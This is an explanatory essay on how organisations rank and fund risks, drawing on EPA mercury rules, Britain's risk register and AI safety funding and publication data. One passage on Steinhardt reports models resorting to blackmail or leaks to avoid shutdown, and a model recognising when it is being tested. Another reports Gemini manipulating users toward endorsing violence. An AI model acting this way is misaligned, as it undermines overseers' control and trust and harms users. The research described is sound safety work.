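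Working down a ranking from the top can waste effort, even if the ranking is sound. Cox (2009) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that this can happen when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated.

### Mercury from American power plants

Governments face the same problem when they can put a dollar value on a regulation's costs but not on some of its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) assessed new limits on toxic pollution from coal- and oil-fired power plants. It estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefit of cutting mercury at only $4 million to $6 million.

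The mercury figure was so small because EPA counted only the IQ points that children would otherwise lose from mercury in freshwater fish caught for recreation, about 511 points in all. Mercury builds up in fish and can harm developing brains. Discounting future earnings at 7% a year instead of 3% reduced the value to between $500,000 and $1 million. EPA put no dollar value on mercury's other effects or on the other toxic pollutants that the limits would reduce.

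The limits' estimated benefits still far exceeded their costs, mostly because the same equipment would also reduce fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. EPA estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year "+ B", where B stood for everything it couldn't quantify. Including B was better than leaving those effects out of the total, but EPA didn't estimate its size, so later officials could treat it as large or negligible.

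In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost when it decided that regulating these plants was "appropriate and necessary". EPA's *Supplemental Finding That It Is Appropriate and Necessary* (2016) concluded that cost didn't change the decision.

The Trump administration reversed that finding four years later. EPA (2020) set aside the benefits of reducing fine particles and compared the cost with only the benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants that the law targeted. According to the agency's summary, *EPA Finalizes MATS Supplemental Cost Finding and “Risk and Technology Review”*, costs of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion a year far exceeded the quantified benefits of $4 million to $6 million, and the unquantified benefits couldn't be expected to make up the difference. The limits stayed in force (EPA, *Mercury and Air Toxics Standards for Power Plants*, 2020).

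Under President Biden, the agency put dollar values on some of what it had left out. EPA (2021) estimated lost IQ points, as well as heart attack deaths among Americans who eat fish containing mercury from power plants. So part of B became measurable within ten years. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) then revoked the 2020 reversal.

In 2024 the agency tightened the limits, and in February 2026, during President Trump's second term, it repealed the changes. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compared the two analyses, which both cover 2028 to 2037:

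| Effect | 2024 rule | 2026 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $790 million cost | $670 million saving |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | No dollar value | No dollar value |
| Fine particles and ozone | $260 million benefit | No dollar value |
| Carbon dioxide | $130 million benefit | No dollar value |

Neither administration put a dollar value on the mercury row, as EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points out in defence of the repeal. In 2024 the priced benefits were $400 million less than the cost, but the agency went ahead partly because it thought the unpriced benefits were significant. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) treats the savings as the net benefit, which in effect values the unpriced harms at zero. Yet it also warns that hard-to-quantify effects aren't necessarily "small, insignificant, or nonexistent".

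American guidance offers a way to deal with such a gap. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations, tells agencies to try a break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to matter. The agency asks how large those effects would have to be to change the answer. At the usual $10 million or so per life saved, the calculations for 2020 and 2026 are:

2020 finding: $7.4 billion a year ÷ $10 million = 740 deaths a year  
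2026 repeal: $78 million a year ÷ $10 million = about 8 deaths a year

The $78 million is the $670 million saving as a yearly amount. The repeal would therefore do more harm than good if all the extra pollution caused more than about eight deaths a year, or other damage worth as much. That threshold is easier to debate than B. If the 2024 values for fine particles, ozone and carbon dioxide still held, they would add up to more than half of the $670 million, even without counting the mercury. This comparison is rough because the two analyses use different price levels and forecasts.

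EPA had evidence that the remaining risk from mercury and other metals was low. In its 2020 review, the highest cancer risk from the other metals was 0.3 in a million. A study of people who live on fish from a lake near three lignite plants put their mercury exposure at 6% of the level below which the agency thinks harm is unlikely. The Biden administration accepted the 2020 review. These findings support a low estimate, which the agency could have published with a range.

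Fine particles are a different case, because EPA had put a dollar value on their effects two years earlier. For the repeal, it modelled how the pollution would change but didn't estimate the resulting illness and death. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* noted that the agency listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the known effects without quantifying them. EPA explained that small uncertainties in many inputs can add up to large ones. That is true, but it justifies giving a wide range rather than no estimate. A register should therefore record whether a risk has no estimate because the science doesn't allow one or because nobody made one.

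The courts may make the final decision on the method. National Law Review reports that the federal appeals court in Washington will examine it in the pending challenges to the repeal.

### Britain's separate list

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, which plots emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks on a matrix. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and rate its likelihood in one of five bands, each covering probabilities five times higher than the last. This matrix is better than the chatbot company's because a rare risk doesn't share a band with one fifty times more likely.

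The August 2023 edition covered 89 such risks. It also described a few "chronic" risks, long-running problems such as AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance that gradually damage the economy, society or national security. The chronic risks did not appear on the matrix. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 of them.

The division depends on whether a harm arrives suddenly or gradually, not on whether anyone can measure it. Antimicrobial resistance counts as chronic, although health services have years of data on resistant infections. There is a good case for treating chronic risks separately, since an emergency plan suits a flood but does little for a problem that grows over twenty years. Keeping AI off the matrix also meant that officials did not have to invent a yearly probability for a risk with no clear starting date.

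But readers can't tell from the two lists whether a chronic risk is larger than a flood. Someone who looks only at the matrix might assume AI is a lesser concern. The chatbot company would have the same problem if it moved dependence and unchecked work to a "long-term issues" page. It can keep such a page for planning, as long as both risks also appear in the main ranking with their ranges and break-even probabilities.

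### Scoring only what people can observe

Some people would rather reduce the number of judgements in a register than improve them. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes breaking likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that an assessor can document. A team asks whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before, instead of guessing how likely a biased decision is.

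Rating a risk against a fixed list of factors makes the rating easier to check. An executive can check whether a system has two million users, but has no way to check "likelihood: 3". After an incident, investigators can see which factors the team missed. The method also works for a new system with no history of failures, and the list makes it harder for a team under deadline pressure to accept a risk based on a good first impression.

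The trouble starts when the factors become a score. Murphy and Matthews offer a rule of thumb in which each rating starts at 1, "Very Low Risk", and rises by one level for every relevant factor, up to 5. In their example, a system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable gets an impact rating of at least 4 for data exposure. An assessor at the chatbot company might score two of its risks like this:

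| Risk | Impact factors found | Likelihood factors found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 3, so rating 4 | 2, so rating 3 | 12 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 (many users), so rating 2 | None, so rating 1 | 2 |

Dependence gets the lowest possible likelihood because the company has never recorded anything about it. This lack of data produces a rating of "Very Low Risk", which looks objective because every factor behind it is documented. The full formula also reduces the score according to how well existing controls work. A control rated 5, the maximum, cuts the score to zero, even though no real control eliminates a risk entirely.

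Murphy and Matthews still allow some judgement. They say that experts should ideally set the ratings, that the rule of thumb isn't rigid, and that the framework still needs testing in real organisations. Some of their factors would also count missing evidence, such as a lack of bias testing, against a system. But a busy risk team could easily apply the counting rule without involving experts. Murphy and Matthews also cite a US executive order that requires AI used by the federal government to be free from ideological bias. That order concerns what AI systems produce, so it is a weak reason to remove judgement from risk scores.

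Marking each factor as present, absent or "nobody has looked" would be a small change that keeps most of the benefits. If nobody has looked at three likelihood factors for dependence, its likelihood rating is 1 to 4 and its score is 2 to 8. The company could then count how many users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day, or how many come back within minutes after it suggests a break. Neither figure measures dependence directly, but both would help the specialists narrow their range.

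### When a wide range wins the argument

Ranges have a weakness of their own, because anyone can win a ranking by making one wide enough. Suppose a manager adds a fifth row to the register, in which an attacker uses the chatbot to shut down a city's power supply. The manager puts the loss at $1 billion and the yearly probability at anything from one in a million to one in ten. The expected loss in millions depends almost entirely on how the company summarises that range:

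| Summary of the range | Probability | Expected loss | Place out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.05 | 50 | First |
| Average, if the specialists think in multiples | 0.0087 | 8.7 | First |
| Middle value, if they think in multiples | 0.0003 | 0.3 | Last |

The same trick can also make a risk look smaller. A product manager who wants to launch a more affectionate chatbot could stretch the low end of the estimate for dependence to 1 in 10,000 and argue that the risk may well be negligible.

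Specialists should give reasons for both ends of a range. Whoever proposes 1 in 10 for the attack should describe how it would happen and why it might not be stopped, and whoever proposes 1 in 10,000 for dependence should explain what protects the users. This is better than penalising wide ranges, which can be honest, because a penalty would push people towards false precision. The specialists should give their ranges before anyone calculates a break-even point, so that nobody can choose a range to get a particular place in the ranking.

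The break-even probability also narrows the argument. The power-supply attack would match the data leak at a probability of 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year, so the manager has to show that the attack is likelier than that, not just that it can't be ruled out. If the specialists can't agree, they can split the row. An attack on a small utility with outdated software and an attack on a national grid have different probabilities and losses, so a single range covering both will be too wide to be useful for either.

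## Deciding where money and research effort go

A register's ranking matters only if the budget follows it. The AI safety field has no shared register, but grants and published papers give a rough idea of whether easily tested risks get more than their share of money and research effort.

### What funders publish

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The document doesn't break these totals down by risk.

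Other funders don't offer much more detail. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its 2025 alignment grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, but doesn't break that share down by risk. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders, the OpenAI Foundation still hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

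The clearest sign of a tilt towards measurement comes from October 2024, when *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by topic. Evaluations and benchmarks had received 68% of that year's $28 million. Grants for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024.

That is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified most grants by their names alone, and $28 million is only a sixth of the broader total that Coefficient now reports for 2024. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who replied to the analysis agreed with most of it and explained that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals, which asked researchers to build tests that didn't exist yet. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, has separately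 blamed low spending on a shortage of grantmakers and said the funder found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. It set a "high bar" for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems. Progress in both is probably among the hardest to show. But one of its eight favourite topics was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Open Philanthropy also admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. Evaluators may know an area well because it is easy to measure, and an outsider can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of measurability.

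The largest recent grants fit the theory less well. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Manifund points out that neither grant appears in Coefficient's public database, so anyone who repeated the 2024 analysis using that database would miss some of the best evidence against a bias.

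### What researchers publish

Counts of papers are more detailed. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with harms to users' thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. The hospital's over-reliance problem and the chatbot company's emotional dependence problem are both in this neglected group.

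Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest measurability as one of the causes. A tester can spot hateful text in a single reply, whereas a user's growing dependence may only be visible across many conversations. They also suggest regulation, commercial incentives and industry's influence on universities, and say the list relies heavily on their own perception. False information was among the most studied hazards in their results, although they consider it harder to identify than toxic text because checking it can take a lot of work. This result fits poorly with the measurability explanation, and companies' need for users to trust their products may explain it better.

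*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in papers that five AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only six company papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction. Strauss and colleagues emphasise access to data. Companies hold the records of how people use their chatbots and may fear lawsuits over what those records reveal. For outside researchers, the main obstacle to measuring dependence may therefore be getting permission to use the records, which a better test wouldn't solve.

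Commercial value also shapes research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. None was specifically about the safety of interactions between AI systems.

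Over a longer period, the field has moved away from theory. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so they are an unreliable baseline. The shift also followed the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers real products to attack and defend.

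These surveys can have their own measurability bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tries to include early and hard-to-describe projects, but says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Someone who spends a year stuck on a hard problem and publishes nothing won't appear in these counts.

### Whether money or measurement comes first

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares 79 grants, worth $764 million in total, with the number of papers in each research area. Whether money or papers grew first varies by area. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for it. In governance, money grew before papers did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Evaluations had no recorded grants before 2024, then received about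 $97 million, nearly all within two years.

The dataset is too rough to show whether evaluation or interpretability receives more money. About two-thirds of the evaluation total consists of the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU, and some of that money has been announced rather than spent. The interpretability total excludes AI companies' spending on their own research, and a $50 million investment in an interpretability start-up is counted separately.

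In one case, measuring a risk appears to have brought in money for more measurement. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. According to Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI's work and so has reason to present it favourably, the test showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI now has a $500,000 grant to develop further tests for the EU.

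The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the industry-backed fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. The fund chose its subjects (biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content) before inviting proposals, so researchers with a good idea for measuring deskilling would have had no obvious category to apply under.

The data can't show whether measurable risks get more than their share. That would take a breakdown of spending by risk, along with estimates of each risk's size and of what more money would achieve. The evidence does support the narrower claim that technical researchers publish very little about gradual harms to users.

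### Wentworth's charge

Some critics think the problem extends well beyond a few neglected topics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because solving them would decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose two new researchers, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Nobody can easily measure how much either of them has improved humanity's chances, but a funder can see that Bob has results.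 If this happens often enough, the field fills up with researchers like Bob, even if everyone is honest.

He adds that a researcher who sees no way to begin on a hard problem switches to an easier version within seconds and finds a justification afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD and giving them a community separate from the existing field.

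The best reply is that much of this "streetlighting" sensibly prioritises tractable problems. A later reviewer on the same forum makes this point and complains that the post mostly reflects its writer's taste for physics-style research. The reviewer also cites an argument by the researcher Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people still do good work. A second reviewer finds the account of flinching insightful but doubts that researchers always need to aim straight at the central problem, since following their curiosity can also produce deep understanding.

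Wentworth largely assumes the streetlighting claim, linking to other posts for the arguments, and he concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. So he explains how such a bias could arise but doesn't show that it has. The fall in agent foundations papers fits his account, but it could also have happened because researchers tried a method and found it unproductive.

Some invented numbers show where the two sides part. Suppose a funder can pay for a project that is certain to reduce a risk by 0.1%, or for one that has a 1% chance of reducing it by 20%:

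Safe project: 0.1% reduction  
Long shot: 0.01 × 20% = 0.2% reduction on average

The long shot is twice as good on average, but 99 out of 100 such projects will produce no results. A funder who renews only grants that produce results will eventually drop nearly all of them, as Wentworth fears. If the chance of success is below 0.5%, though, the safe project is better and the tractability reply is correct. Nobody has measured that chance, and researchers disagree about it.

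Coefficient's recent grants are partial evidence against the charge. An institute for mathematicians is close to what Wentworth recommended. It is less clear whether the $160 million grant counts against the charge, because Irving helped invent debate, the method Bob builds his career on.

### Measuring early forms of distant risks

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2021 that researchers don't have to choose between distant risks and measurable ones. He was explaining a call for proposals he had written for Open Philanthropy. A common worry is that AI systems will eventually be clever enough to fool their human supervisors, with little warning. Steinhardt suggested studying this with weak supervisors, such as crowdworkers with very little time. If a current model learns to fool them, researchers can see how the problem develops and test remedies before a model can fool experts.

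He also distinguished measuring from extrapolating a trend. Some experiments had found that a model's behaviour can change suddenly during training, or that agents abruptly start to exploit flaws in how they are scored. Such results are a reason not to rely on a smooth trend. In finance, his example was that by December 2005, unusually many payments were late on American subprime mortgages issued only six months earlier. This warning sign appeared before the crisis, but UBS, for one, was tracking a different number.

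Later work partly supports him. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found only one company paper in which researchers built a misbehaving model in order to study it, and they expected companies to have little incentive to do more. Researchers have since found a way to test this speculative danger. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists a series of experiments on deception and sabotage, including an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down.

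These stand-ins may not behave like the real thing. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real traffic. A hurried crowdworker may also be easier to fool than an expert, for reasons unrelated to how a superhuman system would fool people. Steinhardt's approach can show that a danger is possible and help people rehearse a response, but it doesn't give the probability of the full-scale danger.

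Not every new test is worth building. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that people were creating evaluations mainly because something had to be done, and that evaluations are unusually easy research to start. He judged proposals by four criteria. The chatbot company could apply them to a simple measure of dependence, the share of users who return within minutes after the chatbot suggests a break:

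| Ngo's criterion | How the measure does |
|---|---|
| Testers can measure it rigorously | Partly: the count is easy, but people return for many reasons |
| It gives information across a wide range, not only at one threshold | Well: the share can rise or fall gradually |
| It concerns something that is clearly worrying | Partly: some quick returns are harmless |
| The result would prompt a useful response | Only if the company decides beforehand what it would change |

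Ngo argues that tests of a model alone often give worthless predictions about effects that depend on the wider world, and he is probably right. But a company that used the first criterion to choose which risks to fund would again favour those that can be studied in a laboratory. It is safer to decide which risks matter first, and then use the criteria to choose between tests for them.

### What a measurement is worth

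Ngo's last criterion can be expressed in money as the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone makes a measurement first. If no possible result would change the decision, the measurement has no value for that decision.

Suppose the chatbot company can afford to halve either its data leak risk or its emotional dependence risk this year, but not both. The leak has an expected loss of $2 million. Dependence would cost $50 million, and to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its probability is either 0.02 or 0.20, with equal odds. The savings, in millions of dollars, are:

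| Probability of harm from dependence | Halve the leak | Halve dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.75 |

Without a test, the company should choose dependence and expect to save 2.75. If a perfect test could reveal the true probability first, the company would choose the leak when the answer was 0.02 and dependence when it was 0.20:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 3.0

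The test raises the expected saving by 0.25, so the company should pay at most $250,000 for it.

Suppose the security team offers to refine its estimate of the leak's probability, which is already between 0.08 and 0.12. Halving the leak would save between 0.8 and 1.2, which is below 2.75 throughout. The company would still choose dependence, so the extra precision has no value for this decision. The choice would change only if the leak's probability were above 0.275.

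An unreliable test of dependence can be worthless too. Suppose a cheap one gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it reports the low probability, there is still a 20% chance that the high one is true:

0.2 × 5.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4

That is more than the 1.0 from halving the leak, so the company would choose dependence whatever the test result. The test has to be right more than 89% of the time to affect the choice. At 95% accuracy, it would be worth about $137,500.

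Waiting also has a price. If the company does nothing until a perfect test is finished, and that takes a month, it gets only eleven months of savings:

3.0 × 11/12 = 2.75

That is what the company could have expected by acting at once, so the delay cancels the test's entire value. Waiting for more data before spending anything on dependence therefore loses the company a lot. It could instead start work on dependence immediately, run the test at the same time, and switch if the result is low.

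Tests are worth more when the options have similar expected savings. If the high probability for dependence had only a one in five chance of being correct, halving dependence would save $1.4 million on average, and a perfect test would raise the expected saving to $1.8 million. The test would be worth $400,000, even though dependence would be a smaller risk than before.

All these prices depend on guessed odds and on the decision at hand. Measuring the leak might still be worthwhile to check whether a fix worked or to notice an increase in attacks. A dependence test could also inform next year's budget, so its total value could be more than $250,000.

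### Hubbard's measurement inversion

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard argues that organisations usually put the most effort into measuring what matters least to their decisions. He calls this the measurement inversion. He also argues that the first measurements of something tend to be the most valuable, because they remove the most uncertainty.

Hubbard's evidence comes from his own consulting. In the 1990s he calculated the value of information for the variables in about twenty proposed IT investments, most of which had 40 to 80 uncertain variables. The large majority had no information value, and those with the highest values were usually ones the client had never measured. For example, companies studied development costs closely but paid less attention to whether people would use the finished system. Hubbard later reported the same pattern in dozens more projects.

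This is suggestive, but the projects came from his own clients rather than a random sample, he built the models, and he sells help with measurement. Part of the pattern may also arise because a company that has measured something well has little left to learn about it, even if the original measurement was a good idea. There seems to be no independent study of how common the inversion is, and none at all for AI risk registers.

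The chatbot company's leak fits Hubbard's description, because the company gains nothing by refining a probability it already knows fairly well. His advice about first measurements is less reliable in this case, because the cheap test of dependence would be the first of its kind and still wouldn't change the company's choice. A reviewer can use the method without accepting Hubbard's general claim, by asking the owner of each measurement in next year's budget which decision it could change and what result would change it. Yu and colleagues counted 170 benchmarks for familiar harms, and another one may be hard to justify on those grounds.

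### Budget rules and their drawbacks

Few committees will calculate the value of information for every proposal. Simple rules can partly replace that calculation, though each can go wrong.

The company could reserve a fixed share of its risk budget, perhaps 20%, for untested risks, so that work on them doesn't have to compete with better-documented projects for that money. The percentage is arbitrary, however, and people may come to treat it as a maximum. If good projects are scarce, as Favaloro found at Open Philanthropy, staff may waste the money on weak ones to avoid losing it. Letting unspent money carry over for a year would reduce that pressure. A risk should stay eligible for a while after its first test, or its owner will have a reason to avoid testing it.

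Another rule is to set money aside for building new tests. FAR.AI's persuasion test shows how much a good one can achieve. But a company can end up building tests instead of reducing the risk. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raised the concern that heavy spending on evaluations would show when dangerous systems were emerging without preventing anyone from building them. Outside testers also need access to models, and Open Philanthropy warned in a separate call for better evaluations that tighter security will make this access harder to get. The company should secure access before it pays for a test, record what each result would change, and keep the cost below the value of the information.

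When a harm is irreversible, such as a user's suicide, the company can act before it has measurements, because a later study can't help the person who died. But someone who wants funding can describe almost any harm as irreversible, and an untested remedy may do nothing or make things worse. The company should therefore act before measuring only if someone can name the specific permanent harm, and it should start with measures that are easy to undo. It can also gather evidence as it introduces them. If a randomly chosen half of users get a new limit on late-night conversations in March and the rest get it in June, the company can compare the two groups in between. This leaves half of its users without protection for three months, which would be hard to justify if the danger were acute.

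Finally, the company can compare its spending with its estimated losses once a year. Suppose it spends $1 million on its four risks. The last two columns use the low ends and midpoints of the specialists' ranges for the untested risks:

| Risk | Share of spending | Share of expected loss, low ends | Share of expected loss, midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 40% | 22% | 9% |
| Data leak | 45% | 44% | 18% |
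| Emotional dependence | 10% | 22% | 49% |
| Unchecked work | 5% | 11% | 24% |

Toxic output gets a larger share of resources than its share of the loss, and dependence gets a smaller one, whichever column the company uses. That is a reason to question the allocation, but the shares don't have to match, since some risks are easier to reduce than others.

The estimated losses also assume that the existing safeguards stay in place. Losses from toxic output may look small because the company spends $400,000 a year on filtering it, and moving that money to dependence could bring the problem back. Before cutting any spending, the company should estimate what each loss would be without the current safeguards. It will probably have good data for toxic output, because it can switch the filter off in a test, but it will have to ask its specialists again about dependence.
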